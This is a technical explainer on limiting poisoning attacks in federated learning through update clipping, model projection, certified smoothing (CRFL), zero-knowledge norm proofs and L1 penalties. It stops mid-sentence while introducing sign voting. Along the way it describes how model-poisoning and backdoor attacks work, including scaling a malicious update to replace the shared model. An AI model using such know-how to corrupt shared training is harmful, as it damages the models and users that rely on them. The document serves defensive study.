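# Bounding local updates in federated learning to resist poisoning attacks

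## How one client's update reaches the shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server keeps the shared model. Clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each train a copy on their own data and send back only the change they propose. The server combines these changes into the next version of the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Its main motivating examples were smartphone keyboards and photo collections.

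The server never sees the clients' data, so it can do little to check whether a client computed its update honestly. A client can exploit this to corrupt the model, which is called a poisoning attack. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their work. One family of defences accepts that some clients will misbehave and limits how much any client, honest or not, can send or how much it can change the model. The way an update travels from the client into the model determines what such a limit has to achieve.

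### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same five steps.

1. The server picks the clients for the round and sends them the current model, a list of parameters w.
2. Each client trains its copy of w on its own data, usually with several passes of gradient descent over small batches.
3. Each client uploads its result. In the original algorithm this is the whole retrained model. Sending the difference between the retrained model and w carries the same information, and that difference is the local update, written uᵢ for client i.
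4. The server averages the updates.
5. The server multiplies the average by a factor η, the server step, and adds the product to w.

With n clients in the round, and equal weight for each, the new model is

w + η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

If η is 1, the server simply replaces the old model with the average of the clients' models, which is federated averaging in its original form. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, use equal weights, which keep the arithmetic simple. (Their pseudo-code subtracts the average update where it should add it. This looks like a slip, since their text treats the negative of the average as the gradient.)

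When every client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the server gets the same model whether it averages the gradients and then takes a step, or averages the models after each client has taken its own step. Many theorems about poisoning concern gradients, and this equivalence lets them carry over to federated updates, though the connection is looser when clients take many local steps. Federated averaging remains the most widely used rule for combining updates, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), so its weaknesses still matter.

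Of the n clients, f are malicious, so the malicious fraction is δ = f/n. The clipping radius τ is the largest size an update may have before the server or the client scales it down.

### A running example with one parameter

A small model makes the effect of an attack easy to calculate. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a published experiment.

The model has one parameter w, and 20 clients take part in every round. The best value of w is 0 for 12 honest clients and 3 for the other 6 honest clients. The remaining 2 clients are malicious, so the malicious fraction δ is 0.1. An honest client with best value b has loss (b − w)²/2 and sends the update b − w, the full change needed to reach b. The server step η is 0.1.

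The average loss over the 18 honest clients is (w − 1)²/2 + 1. It is lowest at w = 1, the average of the honest clients' best values, but it still equals 1 there because no single w is best for both groups. Differences between honest clients' data that make their best models, and therefore their updates, differ are called heterogeneity. At w = 1, the larger group still sends −1 and the smaller group +2 in every round, although the average of all 18 updates is zero.

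The variance of the updates measures this disagreement. It is the average squared distance between the updates and their mean. For the honest clients, it is (12 × 1² + 6 × 2²)/18 = 2, wherever the model is, because moving w shifts all honest updates equally. When everyone takes part, these differences cancel in the average. If the server instead drew m honest clients independently at random each round, the average would fluctuate with variance 2/m.

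Now let both malicious clients send −100 in every round. The 20 updates sum to

12 × (0 − w) + 6 × (3 − w) + 2 × (−100) = −182 − 18w.

Training settles where this sum is zero, at w = −182/18, or about −10.1. That is far outside the range from 0 to 3, which contains the best value for every honest client.

The attackers' influence is the distance between this run and the same run with the malicious clients sending zero. In that second run, the updates sum to 18 − 18w and the model settles at 1. In each round the attackers push the model down by 0.1 × 200/20 = 1, while the honest clients' response removes 9% of the displacement left by earlier rounds. The displacement after t rounds is therefore 1 + 0.91 + 0.91² + …, with t terms, which gradually approaches 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The table starts both runs at w = 1.

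| Rounds of attack | Model under attack | Accumulated influence | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −5.8 | 6.8 | 23.0 |
| 50 | −10.0 | 11.0 | 60.6 |
| no end | −10.1 | 11.1 | 61.7 |

Suboptimality, in the last column, is the honest clients' average loss at the model reached, minus their lowest possible average loss. Here it is (w − 1)²/2, so doubling the distance between w and 1 quadruples the suboptimality. If the attackers stopped after one round and sent zero from then on, 39% of the shift they caused would remain ten rounds later. A defence that appears harmless over a single round may therefore allow much more damage over many rounds.

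Influence and suboptimality are easy to confuse in this example because the run without an attack ends exactly at the honest optimum. They differ once a defence itself distorts training. For example, a rule that fixes w at 0 permits no influence, but its suboptimality is 0.5 with or without an attack. Both measures therefore matter when choosing a constraint.

### Why a plain average has no limit

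The value −100 was arbitrary. If both malicious clients always send s, the model settles at 1 + s/9, and the averaging rule does not restrict s.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a rule combines updates as a sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the output any vector it chooses. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way. The plain average is one such rule. To make the average of n updates equal U, the client sends n × U minus the sum of the other updates. All the updates then add up to n × U, so their average is U.

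In the example, suppose the model starts at w = 1, where the honest updates cancel. One malicious client sends zero, and the other wants to move the model to −1000 in a single round. To do so, it sends 200 × (−1001) = −200,200, where 200 is n/η, the number of clients divided by the server step. Zhang and colleagues describe a known attack, model replacement, that scales a malicious update by this same factor. Attackers seldom know n and η, but they can estimate the factor by trial. Adding honest clients does not help much, since the attacker only has to multiply by a larger number.

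The example favors the defender in one respect because its loss is quadratic. The honest clients' updates correct the model more strongly the further it drifts, which is why training settles at all under a steady attack. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, lists outright divergence among the possible results of a Byzantine attack.

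### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can corrupt the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the client runs the training code correctly on corrupted data. Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, distinguishes data poisoning that changes the labels from "clean-label" attacks, which alter the inputs but not the labels. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates what the server receives, either at the client or on the communication link, and can ignore the data and the training procedure.

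What a limit can rely on depends on whether malicious clients can only lie about their data or can also write their own updates. Suppose the two malicious clients in the example can only lie about their data, and both claim a best value of −100. They then send −100 − w, so their push weakens as the model approaches their target, and training settles at −9.1, which is nearly as bad as before. If the system accepts only best values between −3 and 3, the same two clients can hold the model no lower than 0.6. Such a check works only if something also forces clients to compute their updates from the checked data, because a client that writes its own update can bypass the check entirely.

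Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted attacks, also called denial-of-service attacks, lower the model's accuracy in general. Backdoor attacks change the model's answers only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and otherwise works normally. The two types can overlap, since an attack might ruin accuracy for everyone except a small group of clients, but their effects need to be measured differently. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious fraction from 0.1 to 0.48 on a handwritten-digit task, average accuracy fell by 35% under an attack that reverses the sign of updates. Under backdoor attacks, average accuracy hardly changed, while the backdoors' success rate rose by roughly 4% to 37%.

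Backdoors may also need fewer attackers or fewer rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reviews work that reports that a single malicious contribution can be enough to install one. Suboptimality averages over all the honest clients' data, so a low value is good evidence against general damage but rather weak evidence against a backdoor. The model in the running example can't contain a backdoor because it has only one parameter.

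### What the attacker knows and controls

A limit on damage is meaningful only if it specifies which attackers it covers. Theoretical work usually assumes strong ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the f malicious clients know the server's rule and all other clients' updates, and that they can coordinate. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise assumes that faulty machines know the whole system, and it counts the faulty machines in each iteration.

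Real attackers usually have less information and access than in the worst case. The server broadcasts the model to its clients, so an attacker who controls one of them can normally read the parameters, though perhaps only from an old version. Seeing the honest clients' updates is much harder. How often an attacker can act depends on the system. One that samples a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions may never pick the same phone twice, whereas in a consortium of hospitals most members take part every round. An attacker with continuous access can adapt to what it observes, and attackers can cooperate even if they never take part in the same round.

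It still makes sense to plan for the strong attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a defence that holds against someone who reads the model and writes arbitrary updates also holds against someone who can only tamper with data. A defence that holds against data tampering may not stop the stronger attacker. The running example therefore assumes that both malicious clients know everything, cooperate, and act in every round. It also assumes that the server is honest, since an attacker who controls the server can alter the model directly, regardless of any limit on clients.

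The malicious fraction δ is the least certain part of any such threat model because nobody observes it. If clients can join freely, one attacker can register many of them, and it is an open question what fraction a defender should reasonably assume.

### Constraining, detecting and aggregating

Constraining updates means limiting what every client can send or the effect it can have, for instance by capping the size of each update at τ. The same rule applies to all clients, so it doesn't require judging which ones are malicious. It may also restrict honest clients with unusual data.

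Detection means trying to identify the malicious clients and remove them, which eliminates their influence if it succeeds. In the example, two values of −100 among updates between −1 and 2 are easy to spot. But if both malicious clients copy what the larger honest group sends, no inspection of the updates can distinguish them, and the model settles at 0.9 instead of 1. The damage in this case is tiny, a suboptimality of 0.005, but it can be larger in a model with millions of parameters, where an attacker can match the size and variance of honest updates and still push the model in a direction of its choosing. Heterogeneity makes this easier, as Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also stress, because honest updates that already differ widely make a malicious one harder to spot.

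Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that tolerates some arbitrary updates. The median is the simplest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects the one update closest to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which the example easily satisfies, with 6 < 20. Against the steady attack of −100, both the median and Krum follow the larger group and bring the model to 0. This is much better than −10.1, but it completely ignores six honest clients. Krum's guarantee also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true when clients are heterogeneous. A trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest updates does better here and settles at 0.75.

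These approaches are easy to combine. Jung presents clipping and the trimmed mean as two choices for the function that the receiver applies to each contribution before averaging, and Zhang and colleagues observe that detection methods often clip updates as well. Constraints have a practical advantage under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that many systems use to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server. The server then cannot take a median, single out a suspicious client or clip individual updates. But a client could in principle attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update respects a fixed limit, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* recommends exploring this.

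## Clipping each update and projecting the shared model

The simplest constraint on a client is a limit on the length of its update. The length of an update u is its Euclidean norm ‖u‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Norm clipping compares this norm with the clipping radius τ and shrinks any update that is too long:

clip(u) = u · min(1, τ/‖u‖).

With τ = 3, an update of norm 1.5 gives a ratio τ/‖u‖ of 2, so the multiplier is 1 and the update is unchanged. An update of norm 100 gives a ratio of 0.03 and is scaled down to norm 3. Inverting the ratio to get min(1, ‖u‖/τ) is an easy mistake, which would leave the update of norm 100 unchanged and halve the one of norm 1.5. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which presents a defence described below, uses an equivalent form of the correct formula, dividing u by max(1, ‖u‖/τ).

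The server clips after it receives the updates and before it averages them, so the new model is

w + η · (clip(u₁) + clip(u₂) + … + clip(uₙ)) / n.

Clipping changes the length of an update but not its direction. A malicious client can still push wherever it likes, only less hard.

### How far one round can move the model

Suppose two runs start the round from the same model and receive the same honest updates, but the f malicious clients send arbitrary updates in one run and zero in the other. Subtracting one new model from the other cancels the honest updates and leaves η/n times the sum of the f clipped malicious updates. Each clipped update has norm at most τ, so by the triangle inequality the two models differ by at most ηfτ/n = ηδτ.

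The attackers reach this limit when they all send the same vector of norm τ. They cannot exceed it even if they know the server's rule or the other clients' updates, and it does not depend on the number of parameters.

Zero is a rather lenient benchmark, since an honest client would have sent something useful. Suppose the f clients would have sent honest updates of norm at most τ. A malicious update can differ from the honest one it replaces by up to 2τ, when the two point in opposite directions, so the limit doubles to **2ηδτ**. The same limit holds if we compare the attack with a server that dropped the malicious clients and averaged the n − f honest updates. Dropping them raises each honest client's share of the average from 1/n to 1/(n − f), which moves the model by at most another ηδτ.

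In the running example, let w = 0 and τ = 3. Twelve honest clients send 0 and six send 3, the largest value within the radius. The step then depends on the two malicious clients as follows.

| The two malicious clients send | The server counts | Sum of 20 updates | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 each, without clipping | −100 each | −182 | −0.91 |
| −100 each, with clipping | −3 each | 12 | 0.06 |
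| zero | 0 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 3 each, like the smaller honest group | 3 each | 24 | 0.12 |

Clipping turns a large step in the wrong direction into a step of 0.06 in the right one. That step is 0.03 shorter than in the zero case, which equals ηδτ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 3, and 0.06 shorter than in the last row, which equals 2ηδτ.

The derivation gives every client equal weight. If the server weights clients by the number of training examples they report, a malicious client can claim an enormous dataset and multiply its clipped update. δ must then be the malicious clients' share of the total weight, and the server must also cap the weights. If the server samples clients each round, δ is the malicious share of that round's sample, so one malicious client among 30 makes δ about 0.033, even if millions are enrolled.

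A smaller server step η also lowers the limit, but it is a weak defence because it slows the honest clients by the same factor. At w = 0 the attackers cancel a third of the honest step whatever η is. The attackers' relative influence grows as training goes on, because the honest updates largely cancel each other near the optimum, while the malicious clients can keep pushing with norm τ in every round.

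### Limiting each coordinate instead

A server can also clip each entry of the update separately, replacing values above c with c and values below −c with −c. This limits the largest absolute entry, called the L∞ norm, rather than the Euclidean (L2) norm. In a large model, an update within this limit can still have a large Euclidean norm. If all d entries equal c, the Euclidean norm is c√d, so a limit of 0.01 on each of a million entries permits a norm of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

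With each coordinate limited to c, malicious clients can move each parameter by at most ηδc in one round, and the whole model by at most ηδc√d in Euclidean norm. In a model with a million parameters, the server would have to set c to 0.003 to keep an update's Euclidean norm within 3 through coordinate limits alone. Honest updates usually have a few large entries and many small ones, and such a low limit would clip the large ones.

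Coordinate clipping also changes the direction of an update. With c = 0.01, the update (0.05, 0.01) becomes (0.01, 0.01), which loses the five-to-one ratio between the two changes. Norm clipping would preserve that ratio, but a norm limit of 10 lets a malicious client change a single parameter by 10, which a coordinate limit prevents. Some systems impose both limits.

### Keeping the model inside a fixed set

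A client that sends permitted updates over many rounds can still move the model far. To limit the total movement, the server can choose a set C of acceptable models before training starts. After every round, if the new model lies outside C, the server replaces it with the nearest point in C, an operation called projection. If C is a box in which every parameter lies between −a and a, projection sets any parameter outside that range to the nearer limit. If C is a ball of radius ρ around zero, projection applies the clipping formula to the model instead of the update, with ρ in place of τ.

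Every model in every run now lies in C, so the models from a run under attack and a run without one can never be farther apart than the diameter of C, the largest distance between two of its points. This bound on accumulated influence holds for any number of rounds, any malicious fraction, and any updates. The diameter is 2ρ for the ball and 2a√d for the box. With a million parameters between −1 and 1, the box allows a displacement of up to 2,000.

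In the running example, suppose the server projects the model onto the range from −3 to 3 and doesn't clip the updates. Starting from w = 0, two clients sending −100 drive the model to −3 in the fourth round and hold it there. The suboptimality is 8, compared with 61.7 without projection. If the range is 0 to 3, the same attack holds the model at 0 and the suboptimality falls to 0.5. But a range that is too small can exclude the good models. With a range from −0.5 to 0.5, the model can't reach its best value of 1, and the suboptimality is 0.125 even when nobody attacks.

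The one-round limit from clipping still holds after projection if C is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This is because projecting two models onto a convex set never moves them farther apart. A server can therefore use clipping to limit how far attackers move the model in each round and projection to limit how far they move it overall.

The guarantee gives a neural network less protection than it seems to. A set C wide enough to contain a good model will probably also contain useless and backdoored ones, and the distance between parameters is a poor guide to accuracy unless we know how quickly the loss can change inside C. That rate is easy to calculate for the quadratic loss in the example, but a useful estimate is seldom available for a deep network.

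### Clipping the model and smoothing its predictions

CRFL (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning) is an attempt to turn limits on parameters into a guarantee about predictions. In each round the server averages the updates, clips the resulting model to norm ρ, and, except in the last round, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and takes a majority vote. This is called smoothing. If an attack has moved the final model only slightly, the distributions of noisy copies with and without the attack largely overlap, and the winner of the vote stays the same.

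The certificate belongs to one test input at a time. For each input, the server calculates a radius r. The vote would have produced the same answer with clean training data, as long as the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than r. Xie and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- All malicious clients attack together in a single round, and behave honestly before and after it.
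- They compute their updates by training on partly poisoned data and then multiply them by a scale factor.
- The loss is convex and smooth, the clients' learning rate is small enough, and the gradient changes only gradually when the training data change.
- The server follows the CRFL procedure in training and in testing.

The formula for the radius is

r² = σ² · K / (2 · f · L² · S · P).

K grows with the winner's lead in the vote. L measures how sensitive the gradient is to changes in the data. S is a sum over the f malicious clients, and each client's term is the square of the product of its weight, its scale factor, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its training batches. P is the product of a factor 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 for each round after the attack, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More noise and a smaller ρ give a larger radius.

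The attackers' scale factor matters most for limiting clients' influence. Doubling it for every attacker halves the certified radius, and CRFL doesn't cap it because the server clips the model, not the individual updates. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a client that submits an arbitrary update. It also guarantees only that the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data, which may still be wrong.

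In theory, honest rounds after the attack gradually erase its effect, since every factor in P is below 1, but in practice they do little. With ρ/σ = 5, each factor differs from 1 by less than one part in a million, so a hundred honest rounds leave the certified radius almost unchanged. With ρ/σ = 2, a hundred rounds would enlarge the radius tenfold, but the noise would overwhelm the model. A linear classifier for 28-by-28-pixel digits has 7,840 weights, and noise with standard deviation ρ/2 on each has a norm of about 44ρ, compared with ρ for the model itself. Xie and colleagues found that the largest certified radius stopped growing with the number of rounds, and attributed this to the numerical evaluation of Φ.

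Their experiments use logistic regression on loan records, digits and handwritten characters. For this model they derive L exactly, but only for poisoning that changes the inputs and not the labels, whereas a backdoor attack normally changes both. They describe calculating L for general neural networks as an open question. Without L there is no certificate, so the method is only an empirical defence, and its noise reduces accuracy. When *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, a stronger backdoor attack, the noise level that stopped the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half. The certificate does not cover untargeted attacks. In *FedGraM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one such attack on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, and measured an accuracy of 38% for CRFL and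 74% for their own detection method.

### Who enforces the limit

Sometimes hardware enforces a limit. *Resilient Primal-Dual Optimization Algorithms for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of five electric cars that share 25 kW. An attacker controls the messages of one car and reports a demand of 1 kW. The coordinator ignores the report and assumes that the car draws 7 kW, the most its charging point can deliver. The other four cars then share the remaining 18 kW, so no false message can overload the station. This works because the attacker can't change the wiring that limits the car to 7 kW.

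If the clipping rule runs on the client, a malicious client can delete it, so the server has to apply the rule itself. This is easy when the server can read the updates, because computing a norm takes one pass through the vector and little compute compared with training.

Secure aggregation takes this option away. Each client adds random numbers, called a mask, to its update, and the protocol arranges the masks so that they cancel in the sum, which is all the server sees. The server could still clip the average, but that is a much weaker rule. In the running example at w = 0, the average under attack is −9.1. Clipping it to −3 gives a step of −0.3, whereas clipping each update gave 0.06. The attackers' influence in that round is 0.39 instead of 0.03. In general, clipping only the average allows an influence of up to 2ητ, and the malicious fraction drops out of the limit. One client with a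 large enough update can dictate the direction for everyone. (Projecting the model is unaffected, as the server knows the model anyway.)

### Proving a norm without revealing the update

The server can require each client to prove that its hidden update obeys the limit. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a single-server system that does this with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a number the client computes from a secret value. It hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify that a statement about the secret value is true without revealing anything else.

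1. The client trains, clips its own update, and rounds every entry to a short integer, for instance of 8 bits.
2. It sends a commitment to each entry. The commitments have the property that the server can combine those of all clients into a commitment to the sum, from which it recovers the sum once the masks cancel.
3. For a coordinate limit, the client proves that every committed entry lies in the permitted range.
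4. For a Euclidean limit, it also commits to the square of every entry, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that they add up to less than τ².
5. The server checks the proofs.

A proof that bounds only the sum of squares would not be safe, because the arithmetic wraps around at a large number. Suppose it wrapped around at 101 and τ² were 9. A malicious entry of 45 has a square of 2,025, which wraps around to 5, so the update would appear to be within the limit. The client must therefore prove a range for every entry, even when the server limits only the Euclidean norm.

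Under this scheme, the server rejects an oversized update rather than shrinking it. Honest clients therefore have to clip their updates before they commit, or they lose their contribution.

The proof overhead grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For an update with 262,000 entries, creating the proof for a Euclidean limit took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server took about 20 seconds to check each client, and each upload grew to 75 MB, 72 times its plain size. Lycklama and colleagues also timed whole training rounds with 48 clients. The results below are in seconds per round, and values marked "est." are their extrapolations.

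| Task and number of parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Euclidean limit | Euclidean limit, compressed update | Coordinate limit | Coordinate limit, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 122 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 251 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 (est.) | 208 | 2,216 (est.) | 131 |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 (est.) | – | 5,386 (est.) | 1,114 |

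For the larger CIFAR-10 model, the Euclidean limit multiplied the computation time by 106 and the bandwidth by 36. Compression, which trains the model in a random subspace with 40,000 dimensions instead of 273,000, reduced these factors to 10 and 5 but lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.82. The relative overhead is smallest for the Shakespeare model because that model takes so long to train. The server can also check one round's proofs while the clients train the next, and undo the round if a proof fails. This made rounds 39% faster for the larger CIFAR-10 model.

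Checking a random sample of entries takes even less work, but it no longer guarantees the limit ηδτ. The client commits to its whole update before the server chooses which entries it must prove. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update has to break the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries, and they accept a one in 100 million chance of missing it. This requires about 3,700 checks, however large the model is. But a client that breaks the limit in only one entry out of 262,000 would escape more than 98% of the time, and that entry could be huge. They argue, perhaps correctly, that an attack through so few parameters would have to be incredibly sophisticated. Random checks don't work for the Euclidean limit, since one wrapped entry is enough to falsify the sum of squares.

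### Removing a cheating client without stopping the round

A client with a valid norm proof can still disrupt training by using inconsistent masks, which don't cancel and so make the sum meaningless. The server in RoFL detects this but has to abandon the round and start again with other clients, so a malicious client can delay training even when it can't poison the model.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes the cheating client instead. Each client encrypts its update under its own short key, splits the key into shares for a committee of 512 other clients, and proves that it did both correctly and that the update obeys a Euclidean and a coordinate limit. The server drops every client whose proof fails. Committee members then report any invalid share, with evidence the server can check. Finally, they add up their shares for the remaining clients, which lets the server recover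 only the sum of the keys and decrypt only the sum of the updates. The protocol takes three exchanges of messages, regardless of the number of clients. Malicious clients can affect the result only by choosing their updates within the permitted limits, which is the situation the limit ηδτ describes.

The guarantee depends on how many clients are malicious. Ma and colleagues tested parameters for at most 5% corrupt clients and at most 5% dropouts, so the running example, with 10%, would need different ones. They limit each rounded entry to 6 in size, so that the sum over 5,000 clients doesn't wrap around, and they limit the Euclidean norm to 512. In an update with 1,000 entries, the per-entry limit keeps the norm below 190, so the Euclidean limit has no effect. With 16,000 entries, the per-entry limit would allow a norm of about 760, so the Euclidean limit is stricter.

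Ma and colleagues estimate that clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as in the best earlier protocol with the same guarantee, which nobody had implemented for a direct comparison. The number of message exchanges falls by a factor of 3 to 4.3, which matters when the server must wait for slow phones each time. On a laptop-class Apple M4 processor, the proofs that the new design adds took 0.49 seconds for about 1,000 entries and 7.0 seconds for about 16,000, not counting the norm proofs. According to the conference slides for *Armadillo*, client computation takes 1 to 10 seconds with proofs and milliseconds without them, and the coordinate-limit proof is the current bottleneck.

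These models are still small. RoFL's proofs take about 0.6 milliseconds per parameter on the faster machine. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would keep each client busy for a week per round and require an upload of nearly 300 GB. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from their scope. The overhead seems acceptable for a keyboard model or a small image classifier, but not for anything much larger.

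Lycklama and colleagues claim that updates stay private even if a malicious server breaks the protocol. Ma and colleagues object that no formal proof supports this claim once clients attach norm proofs, because the usual argument requires replacing a secret value after the fact, which a binding commitment prevents. Ma and colleagues claim privacy only against a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

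Splitting the work among several servers spares the clients most of it. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Wu, Luo and colleagues have two servers jointly check, under encryption, that each gradient has been scaled to a standard length. Privacy holds only if the two don't collude. An earlier two-server design, ShieldFL, hid all gradients behind the same random noise, which Wu, Luo and colleagues show leaks enough to reconstruct them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) extends the idea to any number of servers and supports a Euclidean norm rule as well as Krum and the trimmed mean. Updates stay private unless all servers collude, and one honest server is enough to verify the result. Truly independent servers may be hard to find, though. Companies in the field told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such arrangements, even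 with an outside non-profit running the second server.

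## Limiting influence through penalties, votes and restricted directions

Norm clipping shortens long updates and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Some methods instead build the limit into the training rule. A penalty can pull each client's model toward the server's with fixed strength. A vote keeps the sign of an update and discards its size. Other methods let the shared model change only in a few directions, but they still need a separate limit on clients.

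### A penalty with a fixed pull

In federated averaging, a client overwrites its copy of the model at the start of every round. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, let each client keep its own model xᵢ, while the server keeps x₀. Training tries to minimise the sum, over the honest clients, of

lossᵢ(xᵢ) + λ · ‖xᵢ − x₀‖₁,

plus a term f₀(x₀) that keeps the server's parameters small. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries, and λ is the penalty weight. A client may disagree with the server, but every unit of disagreement costs λ.

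In each round, an honest client takes a step of size α down the gradient of its own loss and also moves every coordinate by αλ towards the server's value. The server receives a message zⱼ from each client j, which for an honest client is its model, and computes

x₀ ← x₀ − α · (∇f₀(x₀) + λ · [sign(x₀ − z₁) + … + sign(x₀ − zₙ)]).

For each coordinate, the sign is 1 if the server's value is larger than the client's, −1 if it is smaller, and can be anything between −1 and 1 if they are equal.

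A malicious client's message enters the formula only through sign(x₀ − zⱼ), whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and the server multiplies these by αλ. One client can therefore shift each coordinate by at most αλ per round, however far its values are from the server's. Together, f malicious clients can shift each coordinate by up to fαλ compared with contributing nothing and, as with clipping, by up to twice that compared with behaving honestly. The server computes the signs itself, so a client cannot avoid this limit.

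The Euclidean limit over d parameters is fαλ√d, which grows with model size as it does under coordinate clipping. Li and colleagues also test a penalty on the unsquared Euclidean norm. Each client then contributes a vector of length at most αλ for the whole model, which removes the √d factor. Both versions reached similar accuracy.

### Choosing the penalty weight

In the running example, if a client's best value b is within λ of the server's model, the client's model ends up matching the server's and pulls on it with strength |b − x₀|. If b is farther away, the client keeps a different model and pulls with strength λ. Clipping the update b − w at λ gives the same pull in both cases, so the penalty and clipping lead the server's model to the same final value. The table shows this value when f₀ is zero and the step size shrinks over time.

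| Penalty weight λ | Model without attack | Model when two clients push down | Suboptimality under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1 | −10.1 | 61.7 |

A small λ favours the larger honest group even when nobody attacks, and a large λ gives attackers too much influence. The change at λ = 2 illustrates a theorem by Li and colleagues, which states that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if λ is at least λ₀, the largest absolute gradient entry of any honest client at the honest optimum. At w = 1 the smaller group's gradient has absolute value 2, so λ₀ is 2.

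Their main theorem concerns the error that remains under attack. If λ ≥ λ₀, then after k rounds the expected squared distance between the models (the honest clients' and the server's) and the honest optimum is at most

Δ₁/(k + 1) + ᾱ · λ²f²d/ε.

As training goes on, the first term vanishes and leaves the second, which grows with the square of both the penalty weight and the number of malicious clients but doesn't depend on what those clients send. Here ᾱ is a constant from the step-size schedule, and ε depends on how strongly f₀ curves. The theorem requires every honest client's loss and f₀ to be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. It also requires gradients that change gradually and sampling noise with bounded variance. Unlike Krum's guarantee, it does not require the clients to have similar data.

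The theorem's numerical guarantee is very weak. Li and colleagues trained a linear digit classifier with 7,840 weights and 20 clients, using λ = 0.07 against 8 malicious clients in one test. For the step sizes they used, a companion theorem allows the honest clients' total loss to stay more than 120,000 above its minimum, while a classifier with all its weights at zero has a total loss of about 28. The theorem shows how the error scales with λ, f and d, but experiments are needed to measure its actual size.

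In the RSA experiments, when the malicious clients sent a model with every entry equal to 100, RSA performed close to training without attackers and better than Krum and the coordinate-wise median. In a harder test, each pair of clients had images of only one digit, and the malicious clients copied an honest client's messages. With 8 malicious clients, four digits were missing from the honest data, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed. However, Li and colleagues used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 in different tests, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune λ to it.

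The extra computation is small because the server only compares numbers. A bigger practical drawback is that clients must keep their own models between rounds, which makes little sense for phones that take part only once.

### Why a squared distance does not limit anyone

The squared distance (μ/2) · ‖xᵢ − x₀‖² is smoother than the L1 norm, but it doesn't limit a client's influence. Each client pulls on x₀ with a strength of μ times its model's distance from x₀. As with the plain average, a client that reports a model a million units away therefore pulls a million times harder than one whose model is one unit away.

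Squared penalties are common in federated learning for a different purpose, which is to keep clients with unusual data from drifting too far from the shared model. FedProx, for example, adds one to each client's loss, and the server averages as usual. Malicious clients can leave the penalty out. If the honest clients in the running example use μ = 1, each sends (b − w)/2 instead of b − w, while the two malicious clients still send −100. The model settles where 9 − 9w − 200 = 0, at w = −21.2, compared with −10.1 without the penalty. The penalty doubles the attackers' influence here because it shrinks only the honest clients' updates.

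Senarath, Asif and Muralitharan (2026), in *Subspace-Constrained Federated Learning with Low-Rank Adaptation*, apply a squared penalty when fine-tuning language models with ten clients. They tested no attack, and the penalty's benefit was inconsistent even among honest clients. On a test of commonsense reasoning, its best accuracy was 0.454 for RoBERTa-large, against 0.336 for the strongest alternative, but 0.565 for SmolLM-360M, against 0.581 for plain averaging. Their convergence proof assumes that the penalty keeps clients' updates bounded, which is reasonable only for clients that apply it.

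### Voting on the direction of each parameter

As λ gets smaller in the table above, the model moves towards 0, the best value for the larger honest group. Sign voting goes all the way there. For each parameter, a client sends only +1 or −1, the sign of the change it wants. The server adds up the votes and moves the parameter by a fixed amount s in the direction of the majority:

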